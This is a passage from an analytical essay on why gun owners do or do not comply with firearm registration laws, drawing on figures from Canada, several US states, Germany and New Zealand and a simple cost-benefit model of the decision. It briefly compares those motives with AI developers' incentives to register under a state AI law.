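The government had already registered most of these guns, so the figure is not a registration rate either. Any gun of a model that was restricted before the ban was on the federal register with its owner's name. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) give the numbers for the 2020 ban, and notices in the government's official journal, the Canada Gazette (2024, 2025), give them for the later bans.

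| Ban | Already registered | Not registered (official estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 110,292 | 39,708 |
| December 2024 | 14,521 | Unknown |
| March 2025 | About 3,800 | Unknown |

The government had records of about 128,600 banned guns. Officials thought that businesses held at most 12,000 of the guns covered by the 2020 ban. If that was roughly right, individuals left nearly 50,000 registered guns undeclared, even if every gun they did declare was registered. Some of those undeclared guns will have gone abroad or to the police since 2020. The state knows the names of the remaining owners and what they bought, so they are not hiding from it. They registered their guns when the law required it and later passed up an offer of money to surrender them.

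The figures in the unregistered column are much less reliable. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025) explain that officials took open-source records from 2012 and added 25 percent for market growth. The firearms industry surveyed its members' import permits and estimated about ten times as many unregistered guns. The Parliamentary Budget Officer (2021), who estimates the cost of government policies for Parliament, compared the officials' total of 150,000 guns banned in 2020 with the industry's total of 518,000 and could not fully reconcile them. If the industry was right, individuals declared no more than about 13 percent of the banned guns.

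In its Canada Gazette notice for the December 2024 ban, the government warned that the lack of information about non-restricted guns would complicate any calculation of a compliance rate. Officials planned to base the rate for those guns on the number of owners who declared one, but a rate also requires the total number of people who owned one.

### The claims from businesses

Businesses had their own scheme in two phases, the first of which covered only guns banned in 2020. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2023) estimated that businesses held about 12,000 of those guns, and later notes cut the estimate to 9,000. By April 30, 2025, businesses had claimed 12,195, more than either estimate, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress update of the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* (2025).

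The second phase, in the spring of 2026, added the guns from the two later bans. The government does not seem to have published an expected total for this phase, and both Gazette notices describe the inventory of private businesses as unknown. The Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Shipment by Post of Certain Prohibited Firearms* (2025) came closest to a forecast, predicting a "low volume" of the newly banned guns from businesses. The Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) reported that businesses then claimed more than 61,900 guns in six weeks. Over both phases, businesses claimed about 74,000 guns, more than the 68,000 that individuals had declared by the final count.

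Most of the unexpected guns had probably never been on the register, since officials could have looked up any that had been. Some may have been models that dealers stocked after 2020 to replace the ones they could no longer sell. The number of unexpected guns suggests that the official estimates of unregistered guns in private hands are too low, though dealers' stock is only indirect evidence of what customers own.

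Businesses had clear reasons to take part, since a dealer cannot sell a banned rifle, must pay to store it, and needs a government licence to stay in business. A private owner may simply like the rifle. The second business phase and the individual scheme drew on the same $248.6 million, according to the Government of Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program for businesses re-opens* (2026). Together they received about 130,000 claims, close to the 136,000 guns in the original budget, but nearly half of the claims came from businesses.

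A claim or declaration is also only a promise to hand over a gun. The programme ended in October 2026, and a month later the government had not disclosed how many guns it had collected from individuals, according to the gun-control group PolySeSouvient's *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026). Provincial laws in Alberta and Saskatchewan kept the programme from operating there, which left about 8,600 guns with owners who had declared them.

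### Waiting for the Supreme Court

The amnesty was due to expire on October 30, 2026, but in June the government extended it for the fourth time, until 90 days after the Supreme Court of Canada rules on the 2020 ban. The Court heard the case on November 9 and 10. *Opponents of assault-style firearm ban reach ‘end of the line’* (Otis, 2026) reports that the challengers, who include the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights and are supported by Alberta, Saskatchewan and Ontario, object partly because cabinet imposed the ban by regulation instead of putting it to Parliament. Two lower courts had upheld the ban. The justices were still deciding in late November, according to *Supreme Court to have final say on federal firearms ban* (Bulowski, 2026), and the government expects a ruling in 2027.

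Until then, an owner who was covered by the amnesty and has done nothing cannot be prosecuted. He has given up the compensation, but he may get to keep his rifle if the Court strikes down the 2020 ban. The undeclared guns therefore belong both to people who will never comply and to people who are waiting to see whether they must.

### Refusal, administration or delay?

The federal registry's worst failures were administrative. Gun owners did not cause the ninefold overspend or the unchecked forms, and the 600,000 handguns that were never transferred from one database to the next look more like neglect than defiance. Some long-gun owners did refuse to register, but the total is disputed, so their share could have been an eighth or a half. The amnesty from 2006 makes their behaviour harder to interpret, because by then the government was telling owners that it wanted to end the registry.

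In Quebec, most of the apparent refusal of December 2018 disappeared within 16 months. The provincial register still has about a fifth fewer guns than the old federal count, and an unknown number of guns were never in either register. Both groups are the most likely cases of lasting refusal, though some of the missing fifth will be guns that people have sold outside the province, surrendered or scrapped.

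Delay does not explain New York's low figures in the same way. New York's count came 14 months after its deadline and probably covered less than 20 percent of the state's assault weapons. Quebec had reached 65 percent of its benchmark 14 months after its own deadline. That benchmark is too low, but Quebec's rate would have been as low as New York's only if the province had more than 5 million long guns, over three times the old federal count.

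## Why do owners who are otherwise law-abiding not register?

Some gun owners say they don't register because they expect the state to use the list to take their guns, or because they object to the law on principle. Others don't know that the law covers them, never get round to filing, or doubt that anyone will enforce it. Most of the evidence comes from owners who chose to talk to reporters, and they are probably more political than those who keep quiet, so their interviews show that a motive exists but not how common it is.

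### The reasons owners give

About two weeks before New York's deadline in April 2014, a few thousand people protested against the SAFE Act at the state Capitol. Stephen Aldstadt, who helped organise the protest, told the Associated Press (2014) that owners were convinced the state would next order them to turn in whatever they registered. In Illinois, WGLT's *Registration is now open for Illinois residents who own assault weapons* (2023) reported that the new law would not lead to confiscation. That was accurate, but it did little to reassure owners worried about the next law. Canada's 2020 ban, for example, covered more than 100,000 guns that were already on the federal register.

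The act's ban on leaving these guns to relatives was another reason. Jeff Tutuska, a graphic artist at the protest, wanted his 11-year-old daughter to inherit his AR-15s. The ban applied whether he registered or not, but an unregistered rifle is easier to hand down unnoticed.

Tutuska also objected that his guns were "none of their damn business", and another protester called the law unconstitutional. Paloma Capanna, the lawyer who sued to get New York's totals released, told Smith that gun owners knew about the requirement, so the low count could only be mass civil disobedience. That goes too far, because a man who owns one rifle and belongs to no club may not have known, though people who follow gun politics surely did.

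Unclear definitions make it more plausible that some owners don't know they have to register. Robert Bevis, the Illinois dealer who sold replacement bolts, told WBEZ that some owners didn't realise they had to register pistols with threaded barrels and many tactical-style shotguns. He said the state could have written to every card holder but didn't. The Illinois State Police did publish an identification guide and flow charts, but an owner would look at them only if he already suspected that his gun was covered.

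The effort of filing seems to explain less. New York had a simple online form and Connecticut was still handling notarised paper applications, yet Connecticut's owners registered about six times as many guns per person.

Some owners saw no risk. Joseph Fuller of Cohoes, New York, told GBH (2015) that he had at least one gun he was supposed to register, that friends had told him not to bother, and that he didn't pay much attention. He probably had mixed motives, and I suspect many owners are like him.

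### Johnson's theory of defiance

Five years before the SAFE Act, Fordham law professor Nicholas Johnson's *Imagining Gun Control in America* (2008) described two obstacles to reducing the number of guns. One, the "remainder problem," is that limits on new sales don't affect the guns people already have. Americans then owned nearly 300 million guns and bought about 4.5 million new ones a year, so a law limited to new guns missed about 99 percent of the supply.

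The "defiance impulse" is the urge of otherwise law-abiding owners to keep their guns regardless of the law. Johnson thinks they fear that criminals will stay armed and that the police will arrive too late to help. Some also feel that the government has treated them unfairly. Since disarmament works only if nearly everyone takes part, an owner who expects others to cheat has little reason to comply.

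Johnson argues that once the state knows about a gun, an owner who refuses to surrender it faces a hopeless court case or a physical confrontation, so anyone who would resist confiscation should refuse to register in the first place. He expects most collectors to register, because they want to be able to sell. He expects others to register some guns and hold back those they bought privately, which no dealer's record links to them. If he is right, finding owners on the register doesn't show that they declared all their guns.

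Johnson says in a footnote that his account of motives is "anecdotal" and drawn from twenty years of talking to people at shooting clubs, gun shows, gun shops and NRA meetings. People at such places are likely to care more about guns than the average owner does.

Johnson's data show how many guns are missing from registers. He cites estimates that 1 percent of owners complied with assault-rifle bans in Boston and Cleveland. He also cites the Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, which estimated an average of 2.6 illegal guns for every legal one across 77 countries. When Germany introduced registration in 1972, civilians reportedly had 17 to 20 million guns but registered 3.2 million. Johnson concludes from the international figures that at least three Americans would defy confiscation for each one who complied.

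A count of unregistered guns doesn't show why their owners didn't register them, because it includes robbers' pistols, forgotten shotguns and protesters' rifles alike. The totals are also disputed. Johnson uses an estimate of 10 million unregistered guns in Canada, whereas the Canadian Justice Department's survey of 2000 implied about 1 million. He doesn't apply the 90 to 99 percent refusal rates from American bans to gun owners in general because, he concedes, people who buy assault rifles may be unusually committed.

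One of his own footnotes describes a case in which owners are at least as likely to have not known about the rule as to have defied it. In the 1990s the federal firearms agency reclassified several models of shotgun, which meant owners had to register them. It notified the 8,200 owners on record and closed registration in 2001. People who had bought one second-hand may never have heard about the change, and if they didn't register, they now hold an illegal weapon.

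### Who enforced the SAFE Act?

In the spring of 2013, half a dozen New York sheriffs announced that they would not enforce the act (Mann, *New York's Gun Control Law Gets Even More Controversial*, 2013). One was Tim Howard of Erie County, which includes Buffalo. Tony Desmond of Schoharie County said he would not arrest law-abiding people for possessing firearms (Police Magazine, *N.Y. Sheriffs Won't Enforce Gun-Control Law*, 2013). Johnson's *Defiance, Concealed Carry, and Race* (2020) calls this kind of refusal "official defiance".

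Other sheriffs stopped short of refusing to enforce the act. In Livingston County, Tom Doherty told WRVO (2014) that his deputies would make no on-the-spot arrests under it and that his office would review each case. Dave Favro of Clinton County hated the act but decided he couldn't tell deputies to ignore it.

Jacobs and Fuhr think the sheriffs' statements probably encouraged owners not to register, according to NYU Law. The timing is consistent with this, since the first refusals came about a year before the deadline. But voters elect sheriffs, and 52 of the state's 62 counties passed resolutions against the act. Owners in those counties might not have registered whatever their sheriff said.

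SAFE Act arrests varied widely by county. Clark (2017), in *Disproportionate share of SAFE Act arrests made in New York City*, counted 11,893 arrests by mid-February 2017, 9,593 of them in New York City. Tioga and Lewis counties had none, and Wyoming County had one. Erie County had 254, the most of any upstate county, despite Howard's refusal. Buffalo, which has its own police force, accounted for 78 percent of Erie's arrests.

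These figures cover every offence under the act, so they are weak evidence about registration. The reporter Campbell analysed 7,442 SAFE Act cases up to January 21, 2016. About 82 percent involved a felony charge that prosecutors mostly use against people with illegal, unloaded handguns. Only 31 people were charged with possessing an unregistered assault weapon and eight with failing to register, together about 0.5 percent of the cases.

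Some sheriffs said arrests were low because residents obeyed the law. This may be true of illegal sales, but it is less convincing for registration, because deputies can't see an unregistered rifle in somebody's house. Owners in Ulster County had registered 463 assault weapons by 2016, which Sheriff Paul VanBlarcum told Smith sounded very low. His deputies had arrested nobody for failing to register, and he said they were not out looking for violations.

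### A simple model of the decision

Several of these motives fit into one inequality. An owner registers if

c + rL < pF

Here c is the effort of registering, in money terms, r is the chance that someone will use the record against the owner, and L is what he would lose if they did. p is the chance that the police catch an unregistered owner, and F is what he would lose from the penalty.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that c = $50, r = 5 percent, L = $2,000 and F = $20,000. Registering then has an expected cost of $150:

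$50 + (5% × $2,000) = $150

$150 ÷ $20,000 = 0.75 percent

The owner registers only if he thinks his chance of getting caught is above 0.75 percent, or about 1 in 133. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected cost of registering | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $150 | 0.75% |
| No effort (c = 0) | $100 | 0.5% |
| No fear of the record (r = 0) | $50 | 0.25% |
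| Greater fear of the record (r = 20%) | $450 | 2.25% |
| Double the penalty (F = $40,000) | $150 | 0.375% |

With these numbers, reassuring owners about the record increases registration more than simplifying the form does. The inequality doesn't cover owners who have never heard of the law, since they aren't deciding whether to register.

New York's real p was probably well below 0.75 percent. If 100,000 owners had unregistered assault weapons, which is near the bottom of the range that the estimates for the state imply, the 39 people charged in the 21 months after the deadline would be 0.039 percent of them. At the same rate, an owner who kept his rifle for 30 years would face a total risk of about 0.66 percent. That is close to the break-even point, although the chance of a confiscation law would also grow over 30 years. With 500,000 unregistered owners, the 30-year risk falls to about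 0.13 percent.

The risk of being caught also depends on what the owner does with the gun, and is much lower if the gun stays at home. Bob Kuehne told the Associated Press that he opposed the SAFE Act on principle but had registered the rifle he used in shooting competitions, because he didn't want to become a felon if a police officer stopped his car and found it.

### The trap of registering late

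Illinois kept its registration website open after the deadline. The State Police told WBEZ that the law set no penalties for late submissions and that enforcement was up to local police and prosecutors. But owners who had missed the deadline could register only by admitting it. Bevis, who was suing to overturn the ban, said he wouldn't file late because it would amount to reporting his own illegal weapon.

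The Shaw Local columnist Holland (2024) first told readers that there seemed to be no penalty for late filing. He then corrected himself, explaining that people cannot legally file after the deadline and that the law clearly penalises those who haven't filed.

In the model, an owner who registers late risks prosecution. If that risk is 5 percent and F is still $20,000, the expected cost of registering rises by $1,000 to $1,150, and the break-even p rises from 0.75 to 5.75 percent. An owner who was almost willing to register in December has much less reason to do so in January. More than 6,000 people in Illinois registered that month anyway, so many of them must have thought prosecution unlikely or wanted to put things right.

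Owners also had something to gain by filing a declaration. Officers who check a gun owner's card now see a "Y" or an "N" for whether the holder has filed one, according to the Illinois State Police's *PICA Affidavit Endorsement Added to FOID Status Response* (2023). An "N" means little on its own, but it matters if the officer has just found a banned rifle.

In Connecticut, about 800 applications to register guns or magazines were postmarked after the deadline of January 1, 2014. The state agreed to accept late paperwork if it believed the owner had tried to file on time, according to the Connecticut governor's office's *Gov. Malloy* (2014). More than 200 people didn't qualify. The Day's *Didn't get that assault rifle registered in time?* reports that the police wrote telling them to disable the items, sell them to a dealer, take them out of the state or hand them over. A police spokesman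 said the letters were meant to help people obey the law. But by trying to comply, these owners had given the state evidence of a felony, and they had to give up the guns or magazines they had hoped to keep.

### Protest and habit

In New York, 23,847 people registered, although hardly anyone would have if owners had acted only on the model, with an accurate idea of p. Similarly, the SAFE Act requires private sellers to have a dealer run a background check on the buyer, and by the end of June 2015 the police had arrested nobody for knowingly ignoring this. In *Universal Background Checking*, Jacobs and Fuhr still expect some sellers to comply, either because they overestimate the risk or because they habitually obey the law. The model can represent an overestimate as a higher p, but it doesn't account for habit.

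Some owners also protested openly, which they would not have done if they only wanted to avoid getting caught. Tutuska gave a news agency his name and said he would not register his AR-15s. Roger Krahl, the Illinois gun-shop owner, told reporters that he had at least one gun covered by the law and had registered none.

The calculation can include both motives as amounts of money. With the original numbers, an owner who would pay $200 to stay on the right side of the law registers even if p is zero, while one who would pay $500 to avoid submitting to it registers only if p exceeds 3.25 percent. But an analyst can choose these amounts afterwards to fit any result. They would be more useful if somebody surveyed owners before a deadline and then checked who registered.

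Protest could also weaken the effect of penalties. Brian Olesen, who owns several outdoor shops near Albany, told GBH that the act was so repressive that people had decided not to obey any more laws. If harsher penalties make owners angrier, raising F may produce fewer registrations than the model predicts, though one shop owner's opinion is weak evidence.

### Which motives would a company share?

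Of gun owners' reasons for not registering, fear of what the state will do with the record applies most readily to AI developers, and a company could lose far more than the price of a rifle. The penalty of $1,000 a day under New York's AI law comes to $365,000 a year. If the state is certain to notice a company that doesn't file, and the company sees a 5 percent chance that filing will harm it, staying off the register for a year is cheaper when the harm would exceed $7.3 million. That is not much for a company with $500 million in revenue. The calculation leaves out lost customers, bad publicity and the possibility that a court orders the company to file.

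Doubts about enforcement apply only partly to AI developers, because a large company would have to hope that officials who knew about the violation would do nothing. A company with lawyers is less likely to be unaware of the registration requirement, though an unclear threshold could confuse the lawyers too. The effort of filing matters mainly to small firms.

Political protest seems weaker among businesses. Jacobs and Fuhr telephoned 50 randomly selected gun dealers in New York to ask whether they would run background checks for private sellers. Forty-two said they would handle at least some sales, even though they could refuse and the state capped their fee at $10. Most of those who refused opposed the SAFE Act in general, but some also had commercial reasons. Walmart, for example, didn't want people bringing possibly loaded guns into its stores.

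A few dealers admitted getting round the cap by adding an illegal "paperwork" fee of $20 to $50. The interviews were about background checks, and dealers may not have been frank about everything they did. Still, the interviews suggest that a business that dislikes a rule may go along with it but cut corners where compliance costs money, instead of refusing outright.

Habit may be stronger in companies than in individuals. A large company employs people to meet filing deadlines, and they don't work out the chance of getting caught each time. A start-up without such staff could miss a deadline through inattention, much as Fuller did.

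## Under what conditions do gun registers fill up?

Gun registers fill up mainly when owners buy something, renew a licence or deal with officials for some other reason. A law that only orders people to list the guns they have at home depends on people knowing about it and wanting to obey. Germany tried that in 1972, and most of the guns people already had stayed unregistered. New Zealand opened a register in 2023 that most owners join when they need something, and about 70 percent of the country's licence holders are now on it.

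### Germany's mail-order guns

From the mid-1950s, West Germans could buy most firearms without having a licence or giving a reason, and many ordered them by post from companies such as Neckermann and Otto. New laws in 1972 and 1976 required a licence or registration for most guns that fire live ammunition and banned others. An amnesty let people register guns they already had, including newly banned ones, according to *Forgotten Weapons?* (2021), a study by Dressler, Duquet and Eckelmann for the Flemish Peace Institute.

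Johnson cites German figures of 3.2 million registered guns out of 17 to 20 million, which imply a registration rate of 16 to 19 percent. These figures appear in the Small Arms Survey's *Completing the Count* (2007), which also gives a wider official estimate of 15 to 25 million guns, implying a rate of 13 to 21 percent.

Many owners seem to have misunderstood the offer. A firearms expert told a parliamentary committee in 2019 that people often kept guns illegally because they hadn't known they could register everything, including military-grade weapons. He thought these guns made up most of Germany's illegal stock and that mostly law-abiding people had them. The criminal police rarely come across such guns, which fits his account.

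Germans went on to buy 200,000 to 250,000 new guns a year legally, or about 8 million in 35 years. Local offices kept the records until the country built a national register, whose first count found close to 5.5 million guns and 1.4 million owners, according to the Law Library of Congress's *Firearms Control Legislation and Policy in Germany* (2015). That is 2.3 million more guns than in 1972, and new purchases could more than account for the growth. Few of the old guns can have been registered late, unless many newer ones dropped off the register. Several million purchases are still unexplained. Owners may have scrapped or exported some of those guns, offices may have lost records, or the estimate of 8 million may be too high.

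### How much do other countries register?

The Small Arms Survey's newest worldwide count, from 2018, estimates that civilians held 857 million guns at the end of 2017. *Estimating Global Civilian-Held Firearms Numbers* (Karp 2018) draws on registration data for 133 countries and territories and household surveys for 56. Elsewhere it relies on experts or on comparisons with similar countries. The number of unregistered guns is the estimated total minus the registered ones. The table gives some results from the Small Arms Survey's *Civilian Firearms Holdings, 2017*, and percentages calculated from them.

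| Country | Registered guns | Estimated total | Registered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3.2 million | 3.6 million | 88% |
| Finland | 1.5 million | 1.8 million | 86% |
| Germany | 5.8 million | 15.8 million | 37% |
| France | 4.5 million | 12.7 million | 35% |
| Italy | 2.0 million | 8.6 million | 23% |
| Canada | 2.1 million | 12.7 million | 16% |

These are not compliance rates: Canada comes last because by then it no longer registered most long guns. The estimated totals also vary widely. The Survey's central estimate for Germany was 25 million guns in 2007 and 15.8 million ten years later. Dividing the same 5.8 million registered guns by the older total would give 23 percent instead of 37.

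The Survey's entry for New Zealand is plainly wrong. It lists 1.2 million registered guns, or 99 percent of the total, at a time when the country had no general register. Registration totals can mislead in other ways too. According to a research note by the Small Arms Survey, England and Wales count air guns, France counts swords, and guns can disappear from the records where registration lapses without renewal.

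Johnson used an average of 2.6 unregistered guns for each registered one to predict American defiance. The 2007 Small Arms Survey calculated that average from 52 countries that had both registration figures and independent estimates, then used it to fill gaps for 25 more. It warned that the method works better for a group of countries than for any one of them. For border regions with very little data, the Small Arms Survey (2026) recommends tracking whether guns are accumulating or disappearing instead of calculating a total.

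The numbers in the cross-country table are too rough to show which laws work. The 2007 edition attributes the gaps to guns that people had before registration began, smuggled guns, and guns left over from wars. The Small Arms Survey expects registration to capture many of them in the long run if the state also licenses owners and enforces both rules. New Zealand is trying roughly this approach.

### New Zealand's second register

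New Zealand registered rifles and shotguns for much of the twentieth century, but gave up in the 1980s and licensed the owners instead. After a gunman murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in 2019, the government promised a new register. When the register opened, nearly a quarter of a million people had licences, according to Scoop's *Firearms Registry Delivers Professional And Modern Gun Ownership System*, but the state had no full record of their guns.

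Instead of setting one early deadline for everybody, the law phases owners in:

1. From June 24, 2023, certain events obliged an owner to register all his modern firearms. These "activating circumstances" include applying for or renewing a licence, buying a gun, moving house and reporting a theft.
2. From June 24, 2025, buying ammunition counted as well.
3. By June 24, 2028, every licence holder must have registered or declared that they have no guns.

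An owner who does none of the listed things can therefore lawfully stay off the register until 2028, and few owners register before they have to. The head of the regulator wrote in the NZ Herald that 31 percent of licence holders had registered by the end of January 2025, but only about 30 percent of those had done so before they had to. So in 19 months about 9 percent of all licence holders had registered voluntarily, and 22 percent because of a purchase, a move or something similar.

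The later counts come from Scoop's *Firearms Registry Cracks 400,000th Firearm*, New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026) and the monthly figures of the Firearms Safety Authority (2026), which ran the register until September.

| Date | Licence holders registered | Share of licence holders | Guns registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January 2025 | 72,000 | 31% | 345,000 |
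| May 1, 2025 | 81,400 | 36% | 400,000 |
| June 22, 2026 | 138,115 | 63% | 683,435 |
| August 31, 2026 | 153,311 | 70% | 715,982 |

The ammunition rule seems to have led more owners to register. They registered about 18,000 guns a month up to January 2025. The Firearms Safety Authority's *Licensing and Registry Snapshot* (2025) gives a total of 549,799 at the end of October 2025, which works out at about 25,000 a month since May. The rate then fell to about 17,000 a month. Part of the rise may be seasonal, since duck shooting starts in May.

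Police expect 1.1 million guns on the register by mid-2028. That assumes the remaining owners have about as many guns each as those who have already registered, and the latest figures cast some doubt on it. Between June and August 2026 the register gained 15,196 people but only 32,547 guns, or 2.1 each, compared with an earlier average of 4.9, though the two agencies may count registered holders differently. If the 65,000 people who had not registered by August own 2.1 guns each, the complete register will list about 855,000. A critic could then say that almost a quarter of a million guns had gone missing, even if every licence holder had complied.

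### Distrust and bad data

Many New Zealand gun owners seem to have registered despite distrusting the police. In a 2025 survey by the Council of Licensed Firearms Owners, a lobby group, 85 percent of owners did not trust the police to keep their data secure, according to Scoop's *Firearms Owners “Will Stockpile Ammo” Ahead Of Deadline*. By August 2026, 70 percent of licence holders had registered. If the survey was representative, only 15 percent had no such objection, so at least 55 percent registered despite their distrust. The survey probably attracted the register's critics, but even if only half of licence holders distrusted the police, at least 20 percent of all licence holders registered despite that distrust.

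The distrust has some basis. The police reported 492 privacy breaches in the year to July 2024, up from 281 the year before, and the council says many of them involved the register, according to Scoop's *Firearm Registry Is An “Expensive Illusion" Of Safety*. The council also objects to the cost and would rather the money went to ordinary policing.

It predicted that some owners would legally stock up on ammunition before June 2025 to avoid the new trigger. Stockpiling delays an owner's registration by three years at most, and by less if he moves house or his licence expires first.

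In June 2024, officials checked more than 7,100 seized and surrendered guns in police stations. About two-thirds could in principle be traced, if the last lawful owner had registered them. This weakens another objection to registers, that they are useless for tracing because criminals file off serial numbers. Someone had removed the number from fewer than 3 percent of the guns, although another 28 percent had no visible number.

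A register also needs accurate entries. The Firearms Safety Authority said in June 2026 that about one in three guns on the register had needed a manual correction or update, and that 1.7 percent of entries were duplicates. With some 670,000 guns registered, that is more than 11,000 duplicates. Sometimes two relatives register the same rifle because one owns it and the other stores it, or a buyer enters a second-hand gun as new instead of transferring the existing record. The Authority admits that owners find the website clunky.

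The correction rate of a third includes routine updates, and the regulator gives no breakdown, so the rate of actual errors may be lower. Staff also visit owners who renew their licences and compare the guns in the safe with the register. They can correct a wrong serial number this way, but they won't find a rifle that the owner keeps at a friend's farm.

The largest gap is people without a licence. They are counted neither among the registered holders nor in the total number of licence holders, so New Zealand could reach 100 percent without recording any of their guns. If an owner who hasn't registered lets his licence lapse and keeps his rifles, the total falls and the registered share goes up. The number of licences fell by about 6,300 between October 2025 and August 2026, but the effect so far is small. With the October total, the August share would be 68 percent instead of 70.

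### The Arms Act 2026

Parliament replaced the country's gun law in July 2026, and most of the new act came into force on September 23. The act kept the register and the 2028 deadline for individuals. According to the Firearms Safety Authority, businesses and museums got an extra year, until June 24, 2029, so that the regulator can first build a simpler computer system.

Several changes respond to owners' complaints. The regulator can no longer add information to the register that the regulations don't require, according to the New Zealand Government's *Better firearm laws locked and loaded* (2026). The government's *Licensed firearm owners heard with improvements to Arms Bill* (2026) says gunsmiths can keep pistols and restricted firearms for 21 days, up from seven, before anyone has to record the transfer.

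A new body, Firearms Safety and Education New Zealand, has replaced the authority inside the police. The minister, Nicole McKee, hopes the separation will rebuild owners' trust. But the police still host the new regulator and provide its computer support, so an owner who mainly fears a leak of police data may see little difference.

Enforcement will become easier in some respects. The regulator will be able to issue infringement notices for minor breaches, though that may be 12 to 18 months away. From July 2027, ammunition sellers will need its approval, where they now only have to notify it. Xinhua's *New Zealand's new firearms laws take effect* (2026) reports that the act also bars gang members from holding licences. Any who had one will no longer be counted in the total used to calculate the registered share, even if they keep their guns.

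### Banned rifles in the sales records

In Massachusetts, people need a licence to own a gun, and dealers must enter every sale in a state database. The state banned assault weapons in 1998, including "copies or duplicates" of certain models, but manufacturers kept selling slightly altered versions. On July 20, 2016, the attorney general announced that the ban covered many of these too. She did not publish a list of models, and said she expected dealers to comply voluntarily.

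For *Do Firearm Markets Comply with Firearm Restrictions?* (2021), Balakrishna and Wilbur obtained anonymous records of 954,015 dealer sales. They had three research assistants compare the 98 best-selling rifles of 2016 with the legal definition, and classed as banned the 40 that all three agreed met it. They then used a statistical model to predict what dealers' sales of these rifles would have been without the announcement.

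In the first five days, dealers sold 1,349 more of the banned rifles than predicted, an increase of 560 percent, and over the next three weeks they sold 58 percent fewer. In 2017 sales were 64 to 66 percent lower than in comparable earlier periods, though dealers would have sold none if they had followed the new interpretation completely.

Roughly a third of the trade continued, and the dealers recorded it in the state's database. Wilbur says in an article from his university, Clark's *Many Firearm Buyers and Sellers do not Comply with Assault Weapons Bans* (2022), that buyers and sellers "directly reported their own noncompliance".

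Many dealers may not have thought they were breaking the law, so their records are weak evidence that people will register even when the record incriminates them. The attorney general had reinterpreted an old phrase without naming models, and critics disputed her authority to do so. A dealer who considered a rifle legal had no reason to hide the sale. Other dealers may have noticed that nobody was acting on the records.

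The database also can't show sales that dealers kept out of it. Balakrishna and Wilbur compared its yearly totals with the number of federal background checks and found correlations of 0.97 for handguns and 0.96 for long guns. These correlations are good evidence that dealers recorded their ordinary sales, but a dealer hiding a sale would probably skip the background check as well.

Even so, registration was far lower for guns people already owned. A year after New Jersey made it a felony to have an unregistered assault weapon, owners had registered or handed in 2,000 of an estimated 100,000 to 300,000, or at most 2 percent. In Massachusetts, the shop did the paperwork as part of the sale, so buyers didn't have to come forward on their own.

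### Licences, purchases and time

Licensing gun owners isn't enough to fill a register. Illinois licenses every gun owner, but few declared their newly banned weapons, and the state didn't make declaring them a condition of anything the owners needed. New Zealand's register covers guns that are still legal, so some of the difference in registration between the two places comes from the ban. Nobody has run an experiment that would separate the effect of a ban from the effect of tying registration to something owners need.

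The earlier model of an owner's decision can include a transaction by adding T, the amount he would lose by going without the purchase or the licence. He registers if

c + rL < pF + T

With the original numbers, registering has an expected cost of $150. Suppose the owner can't buy ammunition until he registers, and the coming hunting season is worth $500 to him. He will register even if he is certain the police would never catch him. He will still register if he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone will use the record against him, which raises the cost to $450. For an owner who never takes his rifle out of the cupboard, T is zero and the decision is the same as in New York. Stockpiling ammunition also reduces T until the supply runs out.

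T has this effect only if somebody refuses to complete the transaction. A shop or licensing office can do that, and it usually has more to lose from breaking the rules than the customer does. Sellers of AI chips and cloud computing could check developers in a similar way. If buyers only have to register after the purchase, the purchase still raises p, the chance of getting caught, because the seller's records show that the buyer has a gun. New Zealand's police already search sales records for people who buy guns on behalf of criminals.

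Private sales are harder to cover, because there may be no third party with a business to protect. The Massachusetts figures include only dealer sales. In Germany, old guns can pass from father to son without anyone filling in a form.

Time helps because more owners run into a trigger each year, although a register can also grow without one, as Quebec's did after its deadline. New Zealand took three years to reach 63 percent. If the same share of the remaining owners registers each year, that share is 28 percent, and the result after five years is

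1 − (1 − 0.28)<sup>5</sup> = 81 percent

That would leave 19 percent of licence holders, or about 41,000 people, to register because of the deadline alone. The August count suggests a slightly faster pace, but owners who often buy guns and ammunition tend to register early, so the rest may register more slowly. Many of those left will have old guns, no plans to buy another and a licence that doesn't expire before June 2028. Unlike New York in 2014, New Zealand will have their names and addresses.

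## Do people with the most to hide ever register?

Some do, but they seem to be a small minority. Canadian police could link between 9 and roughly 20 percent of homicide guns to the national register, including guns stolen from registered owners. Among American prisoners who had a gun during their crime, 7 percent had bought it from a licensed dealer in their own name. It is harder to tell whether dangerous people avoid registering or licensing rules keep them off the register.

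### Registered guns in Canadian homicides

The criminologist Gary Mauser's *Affidavit* reports that 201 of the 2,290 guns used in Canadian homicides from 2003 to 2015, or 9 percent, were registered, based on data he requested from Statistics Canada. None of the available Canadian figures gives the share registered to the killer, and this is the closest. Mauser swore the affidavit in 2020 for a gun-rights group's court case against that year's gun ban, and he disclosed that he owned an AR-15.

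The 201 registered guns include stolen guns and guns bought for someone else, so fewer than 9 percent of the 2,290 were registered to the killer. But that total appears to include guns that police never found. Mauser gives an average of 187 gun homicides a year, or about 2,400 over 13 years, so his total must cover nearly all of them. According to *Firearms and violent crime in Canada, 2024* (Perreault 2026), police recovered the gun in only 41 percent of gun homicides in 2024. At that rate, they would have recovered about 940 of the 2,290, and the 201 registered guns would be 21 percent of those.

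Mauser also says that over 90 percent of guns used in homicides had never been registered. That doesn't follow, because guns that were never recovered may well have been registered. His data also include three years after the long-gun registry ended, when most of Canada no longer required people to register hunting rifles.

Statistics Canada's latest figures cover legal ownership, not registration. In 2024, police knew whether the gun was legally owned in 152 gun homicides, about half the total. The gun was legally owned in 37 of those 152, or 24 percent, though the legal owner was not necessarily the killer. For 2022, the Western Standard, a Canadian news site, reported that the accused was the legal owner in 24 of 113 cases, or 21 percent.

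Licence data show a similar pattern. Perreault found that 20 percent of people accused of gun homicides in 2024 held a valid licence for the type of gun used. The share was 30 percent for rifles and shotguns and 10 percent for handguns. Many of these licence holders may have had nothing to hide when the state approved them, as with a man who registers a rifle and shoots his wife ten years later.

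Police knew the origin of only 25 of the illegally owned guns. Fourteen had never been legal in Canada. The other 11 came from lawful owners, with eight stolen, two lost and one bought illegally. A complete register could have led detectives to those owners, though not directly to the killers.

### Where American prisoners got their guns

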